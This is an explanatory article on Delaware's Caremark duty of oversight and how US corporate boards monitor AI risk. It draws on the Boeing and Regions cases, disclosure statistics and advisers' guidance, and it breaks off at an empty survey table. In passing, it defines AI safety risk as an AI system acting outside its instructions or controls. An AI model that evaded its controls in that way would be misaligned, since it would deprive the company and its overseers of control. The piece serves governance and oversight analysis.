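# How corporate boards oversee AI in response to Caremark liability

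## The duty of oversight and why it matters for AI

The duty of oversight, a rule of Delaware corporate law, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring their company's central risks, and to respond to what the system shows. Lawyers call it the Caremark duty, after the 1996 decision that first set it out. A director who breaches it can be personally liable to the company for damages. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so the rule binds most of the boards that now have to think about AI.

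Since 2023 many of those boards have assigned AI to one of their committees, described the arrangement in the proxy statement (the document that shareholders receive before a vote) and added AI to the risks listed in their annual reports. Law firms and governance bodies often advised them to. People disagree about whether this is real oversight or box-ticking, in which a board puts oversight on record but learns and does much the same as before. The disagreement matters most for AI safety risk, meaning the risk that an AI system acts outside its instructions or controls, or gives serious help to people who mean harm. Delaware courts require less of directors than the phrase "duty of oversight" suggests.

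### Suing on the company's behalf

When directors' neglect costs a company money, the company is the injured party, so the claim belongs to it. The board ordinarily decides whether the company sues, and boards seldom sue their own members. In a derivative suit, a shareholder brings the company's claim against its directors or officers, and any money recovered goes to the company. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021) conceded in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a case about two fatal air crashes, that it may seem callous to count an aircraft maker and its investors among the victims. Corporate law does so because the crashes cost them billions of dollars.

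Under the rules of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, a shareholder must first either ask the board to bring the claim or give specific reasons why asking would be futile. In an oversight case, the usual reason is that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves and so cannot judge the matter impartially. This makes the opening motion to dismiss decisive. Before any witness testifies, the judge must decide whether the facts in the complaint suggest that a majority of the board acted in bad faith. Plaintiffs collect those facts from regulators, the press and books-and-records requests, which are shareholder demands to inspect documents such as board minutes under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. The legislature narrowed that inspection right in 2025.

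Directors can breach the duty in two ways. They can fail to put any reporting system in place, or they can have one and consciously disregard the information it produces. In practice, the second usually means ignoring a red flag, which is a warning that reached the board and was clear enough that ignoring it implies bad faith.

### From Caremark to McDonald's

Caremark International, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million to resolve federal charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit and wrote that directors must try in good faith to see that a reporting system exists, and that they would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. He called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

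Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in Stone v. Ritter, a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. The court gave the duty its present two-part form and held that directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. It also classed the breach as one of loyalty rather than care. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Large companies routinely have such a clause. An oversight claim therefore survives the clause, but the plaintiff must plead bad faith, and facts showing only that directors were slow, inattentive or inept are not enough.

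Bad faith is a state of mind, and a plaintiff at the opening stage of a case can infer it only from documents. Zurn (2026) reviewed the precedents in the second Boeing case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Gross negligence, which Delaware courts treat as close to recklessness, does not establish bad faith. Neither does a flawed attempt to fix a known problem or a wrong decision in response to a warning. Judges presume that directors acted in good faith, and the complaint has to rebut that presumption with specific facts.

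For years, courts dismissed almost every such claim. That changed in 2019 with Marchand v. Barnhill, which arose from a listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, reasoning that for a company that makes only ice cream, food safety is "mission critical", meaning so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it. Courts let several more suits proceed over the next two years, and *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) reports that virtually every corporate fiasco now brings an oversight suit.

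In January 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the court refused to dismiss shareholders' claim that McDonald's former head of human resources had ignored warnings about sexual harassment. An officer's duty generally covers only their own area of responsibility, so a chief technology officer would owe it for technology and a head of AI safety for AI safety.

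### Boeing before and after

The clearest picture of what the duty requires comes from one company that shareholders sued twice, before the same judge, with opposite results.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down. Zurn took the shareholders' account as true, as a judge must at that stage. According to that account, the board had five standing committees, but none was responsible for airplane safety, and no committee's charter, the document that states its purpose, mentioned the subject. The Audit Committee's charter covered risk in general, but the committee focused mainly on financial risk. From the development of the 737 MAX until regulators grounded it, that committee never discussed the aircraft's safety or asked for a presentation on it. A former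 director had said that the board had no tools for overseeing safety.

In September 2021 Zurn let the claim against the directors go forward on both grounds, the missing system and the ignored red flag. The parties settled that November. Boeing received $237.5 million, which *Duty of Oversight* ranks among the largest derivative settlements ever, and its board accepted a new structure:

- an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors;
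- an internal safety organization reporting to that committee and to the chief engineer;
- at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety;
- separate people as chief executive and chair.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet above Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Boeing workers had removed them to replace defective rivets, then closed the plug without reinstalling the bolts, and without an inspection or a record of the removal. A federal audit later listed 97 alleged instances of noncompliance. Public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued 25 directors and officers. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) describes the case as a chance for the court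 to expand liability when a company fails again after misconduct and reform.

The court declined on August 13, 2026. The plaintiffs argued that the board had received dozens of warnings through Boeing's reporting system and done nothing, and they spent 95 pages of the complaint setting those warnings out. They did not argue that Boeing lacked such a system. Zurn read the same documents as evidence that the board was overseeing safety. The board had met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The Aerospace Safety Committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, including three times in the week after the accident. It received risk registers, reports on repairs and updates on the channel through which employees could raise concerns. Serious incidents were supposed to reach the committee or the board within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.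 Zurn reasoned that treating all this as proof of disloyalty would penalize directors for doing what Caremark requires.

Her opinion also limits what can count as a red flag. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, reduce the limits to four, and each of them disposed of part of the complaint:

- The warning must make the need to act plain. Directors heard in 2022 and 2023 that workers were wrongly certifying production steps as complete, and the 2023 report admitted that the remedies had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn saw a problem that management was working on, and no call for the board to step in.
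- The directors must actually have seen it. They knew that the aviation regulator had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The plaintiffs could not show that they knew what those letters and notices were about.
- The misconduct it points to must resemble the cause of the harm. Reports of debris left in aircraft, unapproved parts and poor control of tools described real hazards, but nothing in the complaint connected them to the missing bolts.
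- It must concern more than ordinary business risk. An inexperienced workforce after the pandemic and defects in suppliers' parts were, in the judge's view, the kind of difficulty that directors have discretion to manage.

The bolts were missing because nobody recorded their removal. According to a later plea agreement, the regulator had taken numerous actions over Boeing's rules for recording removals. Under the second limit, this warning, the one closest to the accident, did not count as a red flag because the reports to the board were vague about it. On that reasoning, directors can be safer from liability with a general report than with a specific one.

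Lawyers disagree on how much the decision changes. Yim and colleagues read it as a narrower view of liability than the court took in other recent cases, such as Brewer v. Turner in 2025, while Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) presents it as long-standing law. All of these firms advise boards, and Skadden's note discusses at length the competition from states that tell companies Delaware is too hard on directors. The ruling is from a trial court, but Zurn wrote it after joining the Delaware Supreme Court, while sitting in her old court by designation. When AirlineGeeks' *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over 737 MAX Door Plug Blowout* was published, it was unclear whether the pension funds could appeal, and no report of an appeal had surfaced by early December 2026.

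### Four marks of real monitoring

Comparing the two boards suggests three features of real, rather than paper, monitoring. First, the board gets regular reports on a specific hazard. The old Audit Committee's charter covered risk, but the committee never got to the 737 MAX, so a charter that mentions risk, or AI, proves little by itself. Second, the reports go to directors able to question them. The first complaint alleged that before the crashes, many seats went to political insiders and financial executives. Afterwards, the safety committee consisted of people with backgrounds in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety. Third, escalation is prompt, and Boeing's 24-hour target is a fair model.

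The fourth, evidence that the board acts on what it learns, is the hardest to find in any company's records. In October 2023, Boeing's board authorized $100 million to support Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier whose fuselages repeatedly arrived with defects. Members of the safety committee were due to join an inspection of the factory less than two weeks after the blowout. Much of the remaining record shows the board hearing about actions that management took.

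These four marks are the author's yardstick, not a test any court has adopted, and they are stricter than Delaware law. Directors who try to run a reasonable monitoring system have met their basic obligation, even if the attempt is poor. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a firm that often represents boards, describes the standard as a good-faith effort that does not require directors to be omniscient or infallible. Even meeting the stricter yardstick does not guarantee success. Boeing's board had something to show for each of the four marks, and the company still delivered an aircraft with four bolts missing. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises company lawyers to record in the minutes each risk, its diagnosis, the person responsible for it and the response. This is sound advice for a board that monitors in earnest, though such minutes could also help a board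 that only wants to appear to do so.

### The exposure over AI

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported on May 14 that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim over a failure to oversee AI risk, so how a judge would apply the duty of oversight to AI is still unknown. The first Caremark claim to reach trial was brought against Meta's directors over Facebook users' privacy. The trial opened on July 16, 2025, and the case settled on the second of eight scheduled days (Bloomberg Law, *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval*, 2026; KSL, *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*). The company received $190 million in the settlement, compared with the $8 billion shareholders had once sought.

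Shareholders have nevertheless begun to sue over AI in California. In August 2026, an Apple shareholder brought a derivative suit in federal court there against the company's directors and executives. According to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*, the plaintiff alleges that the defendants knowingly used copyrighted material to develop Apple's AI services and knew the copyright owners were likely to sue.

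The suit against Alphabet, Google's parent, is broader. Phil Rosen, a shareholder, filed Rosen v. Pichai in San Jose on November 11, 2026 against chief executive Sundar Pichai, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and ten others. The 74-page complaint, as described in Rijo's (2026) *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, accuses them of letting Google train its models on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors that this was "responsible AI". It singles out three audit committee members because they had particular responsibility for risk. It also argues that Alphabet overpaid for the $169.6 billion of its own shares it bought back, because investors did not know of the legal risk in its models. Rosen wants damages, the return of executive pay and changes to how the board oversees compliance with copyright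 and biometric privacy law. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, the suit claims that the board ignored warnings that unlawful training was producing a wave of litigation. These are only allegations, and Alphabet had not responded by late November.

Both suits are in California courts, but they fall under different states' laws. American courts generally judge directors' duties by the law of the state where the company is incorporated. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, so Caremark and the Boeing decisions should govern Rosen's claim for breach of duty. His claim about proxy statements falls under federal law. Apple is a California corporation, so California law governs its directors' duties, and a judge may consult Delaware cases but does not have to follow them.

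Both complaints concern training data, and Rosen's also concerns voiceprints. On these accounts, neither is about AI safety risk. Current law gives plaintiffs a reason to focus on data. Existing law covers copyright and biometric privacy, and plaintiffs can cite the suits that authors and artists have already filed against the companies as warnings that the directors must have seen. If a model evades its controls or helps a stranger commit a crime, it may not break any law that binds the company. In 2026, Zurn relied on a decision about the software company SolarWinds, whose products hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The judge in that case held that, unless a statute or regulation provides otherwise, how hard a company works to prevent crimes by outsiders is a business decision. He knew of no Delaware case that had imposed oversight liability for failing to monitor business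 risk alone.

The line is not absolute. The SolarWinds judge could imagine an extreme case in which it would not apply, and Zurn's own test for a red flag includes signs that a company is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". But unless a statute makes safety a legal obligation, as new laws for AI developers have begun to do, a shareholder who sued over an AI safety failure would be asking for something Delaware courts have not yet granted.

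## The case that boards are building real oversight of AI

People who see boards' work on AI as real oversight point to cybersecurity. Boards first made a committee responsible for it, then arranged regular reports from the executives in charge, and then found or trained directors who could follow those reports. On this view, boards are now repeating the sequence with AI, and the thin descriptions in today's proxy statements reflect an early stage. Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026) write in *AI in the Boardroom*, a memo from the law firm Fenwick, that directors have a duty to monitor AI much as they monitor cybersecurity, particularly where AI is a mission-critical risk.

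### The cybersecurity precedent

EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) provides data to check the comparison. The accounting firm read the annual reports and proxy statements of 80 companies in the Fortune 100, the hundred US companies with the highest revenue, and counted what they disclosed about cybersecurity and AI.

| Share of the 80 companies disclosing | AI, 2024 | AI, 2025 | Cyber, 2019 | Cyber, 2023 | Cyber, 2025 |
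|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee in charge | 11% | 40% | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| How management reports to the board | 6% | 16% | 57% | 84% | 100% |
| How often management reports | 5% | 9% | 44% | 77% | 99% |
| Director expertise, held or sought | 26% | 44% | 53% | 78% | 86% |

In addition, 48% mentioned AI in the proxy statement's section on risk oversight in 2025, against 16% a year earlier.

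The order of events fits the optimists' account. In 2019 most of these companies had a committee for cybersecurity, but fewer than half disclosed how often management reported. By 2025 nearly all did. The 2025 figures for AI follow the same pattern as the 2019 cybersecurity figures, though they are lower, and the share of companies with a committee for AI rose by 29 percentage points in one year.

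But federal rules contributed to the rise in the cybersecurity figures. EY (2024) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, now requires listed companies to disclose how the board governs cyber risk. Between 2023 and 2025, as that rule took effect, the share of companies naming an executive who briefs the board on cybersecurity rose from 56% to 89%, and the share describing practice drills rose from 13% to 58%. The 2023 column shows that companies had made some progress on their own before then.

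AI has no equivalent rule, and the SEC has been moving away from such rules. Niemann (2025), who works with audit committees at EY, reports that SEC chair Paul Atkins withdrew several proposed cybersecurity rules for financial firms and a proposed rule on how those firms use AI with investors. For the analogy to hold, companies would have to do voluntarily for AI what they did for cybersecurity partly because they had to.

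### Full board, audit committee or technology committee

A board can oversee AI as a full board, assign it to an existing committee or set up a technology committee. *How Boards Can Enhance Technology Oversight to Unlock Potential* (Henderson, Smith and Edgerton, 2025) gives reasons for each option, based on interviews at 18 companies.

Full-board oversight can work where technology affects everything on the agenda, or where every director understands it. One industrial company dissolved its technology committee and returned its work to the full board because technology had become central to strategy and directors were increasingly interested in it. The drawback is less depth, and some directors of technology companies said that a smaller group can examine a subject more closely without overloading the main meeting.

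Most companies use an existing committee to oversee AI, usually the audit committee. It already oversees risk in general, so AI fits its remit. But audit committees are busy, and they may concentrate on what could go wrong and neglect the opportunities. Some boards divide oversight among several committees. At one insurer, the audit and risk committee oversees technology risk, the finance committee oversees spending on digital projects, and another committee oversees technology acquisitions.

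A technology committee gives a few directors time to question executives in detail. But the board must coordinate it with other committees and may find it hard to close down, so one board wrote an end point into the committee's mandate. At a financial company, three directors met the chief information officer every month as a task force. After a year, the board made the group a formal committee, partly to strengthen its authority and partly because of how regulators might see it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive mattered, but the monthly meetings were useful either way.

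Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, found technology committees on 17% of S&P 500 boards, up from 15% in 2022 and 10% in 2018. Most of that growth came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI can't be the main reason for it. (EY's earlier review put the share at 13% in 2025. The two series don't match, and the difference between them is not a one-year jump.)

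The choice of committee seems to affect what companies disclose. In EY's Fortune 100 sample, 21% assigned AI oversight to the audit committee and 25% to another committee, with a few using both. Companies that used another committee tended to describe its work on AI more fully, and more of them had written that work into its charter.

### Why the counts run from 54% to 8%

The highest count of board oversight comes from Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, which recommends to investment funds how to vote their shares. Its count is from Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, which reviewed the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100. The lowest comes from a rival adviser, ISS, whose *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers almost the whole US stock market.

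| Source | Companies | Date | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger | S&P 100 | 2025 | The full board or a committee oversees AI | 54% |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | 2025 | AI appears in the section on risk oversight | 48% |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | 2025 | A committee oversees AI | 40% |
| Henderson and colleagues | S&P 500 | 2025 | AI is among a committee's responsibilities | 20% |
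| ISS | 3,048 companies | January 2026 | Board-level oversight of AI | 8% |

Company size explains much of the spread in these figures. The share of companies that make a board committee responsible for AI is the closest thing to a common measure, and it falls steadily as the sample widens. Wenger's 54% becomes about 34% without the companies that keep AI with the full board, close to EY's 40% for companies of similar size. Across the S&P 500, the figure is 20%, or about 100 companies. If all of those are among the 245 that ISS found, about 145 remain among the roughly 2,550 smaller companies, or less than 6%.

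EY notes that its 48% includes some companies that only named AI in a list of risks. Every figure in the table also measures disclosure, so the figures can miss boards that discuss AI without the company saying so. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), reports that more than 62% of directors surveyed were setting aside agenda time for AI.

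Written AI policies are less common than board oversight among the largest companies. Wenger found a policy, or a clear description of one, at 45% of the S&P 100, and both a policy and board oversight at 28%. About a quarter of these companies disclosed board oversight but no policy, and 17% disclosed a policy but no board oversight. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 21% of the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, had a policy in 2026, up from 15%. ISS found 9% in its much larger sample.

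Some lawyers who advise boards read the evidence much as ISS does. In *Board Oversight and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the law firm WilmerHale, Geltzer, Lewis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that only a minority of boards have formal frameworks or clear metrics for AI.

### Directors who know about AI

More boards also report having directors with AI experience. According to Henderson and Smith, 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022. Only 5% of individual directors had such experience, up from 1%. The company figure is much higher because a company needs only one such director to count. In the wider market, ISS found that 16% of companies had at least one director with AI skills, and warned that many boards depend on a single person.

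Companies decide for themselves what counts as AI experience. In EY's 2025 sample, it ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Most companies that added AI to a director's biography that year did so for someone already on the board. Some of those directors had probably since learned a good deal about AI, but for others the company may have changed only the biography.

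Directors' recruiting priorities give less support to the view that boards are building real oversight of AI. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, 81% rated cultural fit as very important in a new board member, while only 27% said the same of specialized expertise in fields such as AI. But among directors who wanted a colleague replaced, the share who blamed insufficient expertise rose from 21% to 39% in a year.

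Some boards may not need a specialist. Technology executives told Henderson and colleagues that a narrow expert might micromanage them, and institutional investors were more interested in how the whole board learns. Boeing's reformed safety committee suggests a middle course, in which several members know the business and its engineering well enough to question a report.

### Two proxy statements

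Citigroup and Lockheed Martin show what an investor can learn from a relatively full disclosure. Both examples come from Wenger's review of 2025 filings.

Citigroup assigns oversight of AI to its Technology Committee, which reviews trends that may affect strategy, including AI, and receives information from management on the bank's policies and standards for generative AI. Citigroup names no director with AI-specific expertise but says its directors receive training on the subject. An investor can tell from this which directors are responsible and what kind of information they get. Wenger does not say which executive reports to the committee, how often, or whether the committee has ever made management change its plans. The most concrete hazard, that criminals will use AI to get past identity checks, appears in the annual report's discussion of risk.

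Lockheed Martin, the defense contractor, goes further, and Wenger calls its disclosure "exceptional". The full board keeps primary responsibility, and three committees take parts of it:

- The audit committee has discussed the use of AI in finance, accounting and auditing with executives and specialists.
- The classified business and security committee "regularly assesses" AI in classified programs.
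- The governance committee oversees a sustainability plan that includes training AI developers in ethical principles.

Lockheed also identifies the directors who have AI expertise. Its disclosure is more informative than Citigroup's, but the most sensitive work is in the classified programs, where outsiders can learn least. "Regularly" is also vague. Even on cybersecurity, where 99% of the companies in EY's sample said something about how often management reports, only 60% specified a frequency of at least once a year or once a quarter. The others used words such as "regularly" or "periodically".

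Wenger suggests that Lockheed's disclosures may explain why shareholders put no AI proposals on its ballot. Lockheed's industry is at least as likely an explanation, since ISS finds that such proposals go mainly to large technology and e-commerce companies, and Lockheed is neither.

### What the advisers ask boards to do

If boards followed the published advice closely, their oversight would be far more substantial than most proxy statements suggest. NACD had already urged boards to revise their structures in 2024. *Technology Governance* (2024) lists ten recommendations from an NACD commission, beginning with "Upgrade board structures for technology governance." The 2025 guide by Sandlin and colleagues is more practical. Its main steps on oversight are these:

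1. The directors agree on why AI matters to the company and divide the work between the full board and its committees.
2. They write that division into the committee charters. The audit committee takes risk management, data protection and the accuracy of what the company says about AI. The nominating committee takes directors' skills and checks the AI credentials they claim. The compensation committee takes pay targets and the effect on the workforce.
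3. They ask management for a map of the AI tools in use, the data those tools can reach and the controls on them.
4. They set a schedule for reports. Quarterly may be too slow, and the guide suggests monthly or even fortnightly updates where necessary.
5. They hear from outside experts as well as from management.
6. They make sure that named executives are responsible for AI and that there is a process for escalating problems.

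The guide also warns against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their oversight. This is a serious risk with AI, because few directors can judge independently which facts management should report. Bafus and colleagues observe that directors depend almost entirely on management for information. They suggest that directors could use AI tools to analyze board papers, with safeguards for confidentiality. They also want each AI system to have an owner, a record of how it reaches decisions and a channel through which employees can object. Systems that make decisions autonomously should get closer scrutiny than, say, a tool for forecasting supplies.

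*Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, argues that a patchwork of AI controls below board level does not satisfy the Caremark duty. The firm suggests that boards consider requiring at least one member of the audit, risk or governance committee to have AI experience, and adding AI to that committee's charter. It also warns that no regulation sets a baseline that would assure directors they had done enough.

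This advice covers regular reports, capable directors and prompt escalation, which are three of the four marks of real monitoring. It is weaker on what the reports should contain. NACD's suggested indicators for AI risk are the number of outside AI tools in use, the number of unsanctioned tools found in audits, total spending on outside tools and the share of that spending that goes to the three largest vendors. A board could track all four without learning that a tool had acted outside its instructions.

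### Whether liability drives the practice

Law firms present the duty of oversight as a reason to act, and their advice must have some influence on boards. Bafus and colleagues cite Firemen's Retirement System v. Sorenson, a 2021 case about a data breach at Marriott. The Court of Chancery wrote that corporate governance "must evolve" to address cyber risk, although it dismissed the suit.

If fear of liability were the main cause, boards should have moved faster after Marchand in 2019, when courts began letting more oversight suits proceed. EY's data on cybersecurity oversight show no such acceleration. The share of companies in its sample with a committee in charge of cybersecurity rose from 81% in 2019 to 87% in 2021 and 92% in 2023. This is weak evidence, because most of these companies already had such a committee before the ruling, so the share had little room to rise.

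The differences between companies are more informative. Delaware imposes the same duty on directors of small and large companies, yet about half of the largest companies disclose AI oversight, compared with 8% across the market. Large companies face more lawsuits and pay for more legal advice, so liability could explain part of the gap. But it can't explain the rate in Europe, where Castro and colleagues found that boards oversaw AI at around seven in ten large companies in 2026, a significant increase on the year before. Few of those companies are subject to Delaware law. The European Union's AI Act may have pushed some of them to act, but their boards clearly had reasons other than Caremark.

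Three other causes could be at work in the United States. One is the SEC's long-standing rule that companies must describe the board's role in risk oversight in the proxy statement. The rule gives companies a section where they can discuss AI, but it doesn't mention AI, and it was in force for more than a decade before companies discussed AI there. In December 2025 an SEC advisory committee recommended specific disclosure of how boards oversee AI, but this was only a recommendation, and it came after the jump in the 2025 filings.

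Shareholder proposals are a poor explanation for the growth in board oversight of AI. According to Wenger, Glass Lewis counted nine proposals in 2025 that dealt explicitly with companies' use of AI, the same number as in 2024. Over the same year, the share of companies in EY's study that assigned AI oversight to a board committee almost quadrupled.

Pressure from large investors fits the timing better. In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, 65% of US investors said that all companies should clearly disclose how the board oversees AI, and 49% wanted the responsibility written into a charter or similar document. Late in 2025, EY interviewed the people responsible for company engagement at 19 institutional investors managing $45 trillion (EY, 2026). EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* lists what they wanted to know, including which committee is responsible, who from management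 briefs the board and how often. Companies have begun to disclose which committee is responsible, but mostly not who briefs the board or how often.

Investors can vote against directors who oversee AI poorly, and the proxy adviser Glass Lewis has a policy on when to recommend this. *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026), a summary by the law firm Weil, says the adviser may oppose individual directors, case by case, when there is evidence that poor oversight or management of AI caused material harm to shareholders. This test is easier to meet than Caremark's because it doesn't require proof of bad faith, but the penalty is also much lighter. Castro and colleagues counted 63 director nominees across Glass Lewis's US coverage who failed to win majority support in 2026, and only four of them had left their boards.

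Investor demand therefore looks like a stronger cause of board oversight than liability, though this evidence can't show how much each contributes. Lawyers probably have more influence on the form oversight takes, such as the wording of charters and minutes. If investors are the main audience, boards won't necessarily stop this work because the Boeing ruling was lenient. But investors see only what companies publish, so they can reward a company for having a committee far more easily than for the quality of the committee's work.

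## The case that the practice mainly protects directors

Critics of the practice think that courts, like investors, reward boards for having formal oversight procedures. They reason that directors are liable under Caremark only if they acted in bad faith, that a documented system of committees, reports and minutes is strong evidence against bad faith, and that documents cost less than changing how the company operates. If all three premises are true, a well-advised board will produce the documents whether or not anything else changes.

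The law professor Kimberly Krawiec made a general version of this argument in 2003, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. She argued that companies' internal compliance programs did little to deter misconduct and might largely serve to make the companies look legitimate and reduce their legal liability.

In *Conceptualizing Caremark*, law professor Roy Shapira shares the worry about cosmetic compliance but thinks the Caremark duty reduces the problem. Directors have strong incentives not to know about decisions that put profit before everything else, and the duty makes it dangerous for them to remain ignorant of a central risk. When shareholders allege that a board ignored red flags, judges examine whether its oversight was only for show. Shapira concedes that the duty has drawbacks, including judges' hindsight bias, but expects it to do more good than harm. He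 therefore disagrees with the critics about the second premise, how much a paper record protects directors.

The premise about bad faith is settled law. Shapira adds that directors almost never pay damages out of their own pockets, and that when he wrote, none of the leading cases since 2019 had ended in a trial verdict for shareholders. Even directors who never expect to pay damages have reason to keep a record that can get a suit dismissed early, because a suit that survives a motion to dismiss brings depositions, legal costs and the publication of embarrassing documents.

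### A bank with plenty of paper

The directors of Regions, an Alabama bank, failed to get the case against them dismissed even though the bank had committees, minutes and a lawyers' review. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick (2025), the chief judge of the Court of Chancery, made that ruling in *Brewer v. Turner*.

From August 2018 to July 2021, Regions charged overdraft fees on purchases that customers had enough money to cover when the bank approved them, because other payments went through first and emptied the account. Throughout this time, the board's risk and audit committees monitored the relevant regulations, and staff had a working group on the subject. Directors discussed overdraft practices in February and October 2019, and at the October meeting the two committees resolved to change the order in which the bank processed payments.

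In November 2019 the board received a draft complaint from Jeffrey Lee, the bank's former deputy general counsel. Lee wrote that the fees were illegal, that Regions had fired him for objecting to them, and that executives were delaying the change until they found other revenue to replace the fees. Regions settled with him that month and hired a law firm to review the practice. According to the minutes of a December board meeting, the audit committee was satisfied with the bank's plan, and the changes would come within 14 to 18 months. A federal consumer regulator later found that customers had paid $141 million in these fees. Regions paid $191 million in refunds and penalties.

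McCormick took one paragraph to reject the claim that the bank had no monitoring system, writing that there was "no straight-faced argument" for it. The documents fully protected the directors against that claim. But she let the plaintiff proceed against 13 current and former directors on the claim that they had ignored a red flag. The directors argued that they had responded to Lee's warning, only more slowly than the plaintiff would have liked. McCormick answered that hiring a lawyer is not enough by itself, and that a court can infer bad faith when a board consciously delays ending a practice it knows is illegal.

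The directors may still win, since this was only the opening motion and McCormick wrote that some of the defense's points might ultimately prevail. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal in December 2025, according to Casemine's *Strict Limits on Interlocutory Appeals from Caremark Demand‑Futility Rulings*, so they will have to make their case in her court first.

The second premise is therefore only partly true. Documents defeat the claim that a board had no system, but they can also prove that directors knew about a specific illegal practice and let it continue. Yim and colleagues see this as the main difference from the 2026 Boeing case, where nothing suggested that the board had deliberately put off obeying the law. This exception may matter less for AI, because few laws yet govern how companies control it.

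Regions also illustrates the third premise. Its committees, working group and legal review can't have cost nearly $141 million, so for a time it was cheaper to study the fees than to stop charging them. Boeing is the counterexample, because its safety committee's long record of meetings and technical reports would have been hard to produce without doing much of the oversight. But a board can add "artificial intelligence" to a committee charter in an afternoon, and until a court decides a case about AI, directors won't know whether that is enough or whether they need a record like Boeing's.

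### Minutes as evidence

Shareholders can't question directors before suing, so they depend on their right to request the company's books and records. For some years, judges interpreted that right more and more generously. Shapira reports that one judge ordered Facebook to hand over directors' private emails, and that the plaintiffs in the first Boeing case had 630,000 pages of internal documents.

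Delaware's legislature reversed much of this in March 2025. An ordinary request now reaches only a fixed list of formal documents. The list includes the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that directors received in connection with actions they took, which may leave out briefings that ended without a decision. The shareholder must describe the purpose and the documents with reasonable particularity, and the documents must relate specifically to that purpose. Emails are normally out of reach, with two exceptions:

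- If the company has no minutes or lacks certain other basic records, a court can order it to produce the functional equivalent, which may include emails.
- A shareholder can get other specific records by showing a compelling need for them, and by proving with clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential to the purpose.

The amendment makes minutes the main evidence of what a board did. It also rewards companies for keeping complete minutes, because those that do can usually keep their emails private. Company lawyers often draft the minutes, knowing that a judge may read them. In a case about Walmart's opioid sales, the judge said, "Sophisticated and well-advised individuals do not formally document bad faith decisions" (quoted by Shapira).

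Careful drafting has limits as a defense. If the minutes don't mention a central risk, courts can infer that the board never discussed it, and Shapira notes that heavy redactions can lead to the same inference. The plaintiff in the Regions case made her request in 2022, under the old rules, and received about 20,000 pages. But shareholders can still get documents like the December 2019 minutes, with their timetable of 14 to 18 months.

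Pierluigi Matera, a visiting law professor at Boston University, examines what happens before a warning reaches the minutes. He observes in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that companies increasingly use AI to check compliance, detect anomalies and sort internal complaints. These tools help determine which risks the board hears about. Directors can't consciously disregard a warning they never receive, so a tool that misses a problem may also protect them from liability for it.

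Matera doesn't think this lets boards safely remain ignorant. He argues that the legal standard stays the same, but that evidence the monitoring tool is failing becomes a new kind of red flag. This could be a sudden fall in the number of alerts, or a whistleblower's complaint about something the tool never detected. Directors who see such signs and keep relying on the tool may be acting in bad faith. He therefore expects minutes, test results and records of periodic reviews to matter more. His argument is about legal doctrine, and he doesn't count how many boards depend on such tools. But if he is right, boards will have another reason to document their oversight, and they will also need to understand the monitoring tool.

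### What directors report doing

Evidence from inside boardrooms could show whether boards do more than their filings reveal. NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) asked directors and others who serve public company boards what their boards had done about AI, and 146 people answered. These are some of the results:

| What the board had done | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
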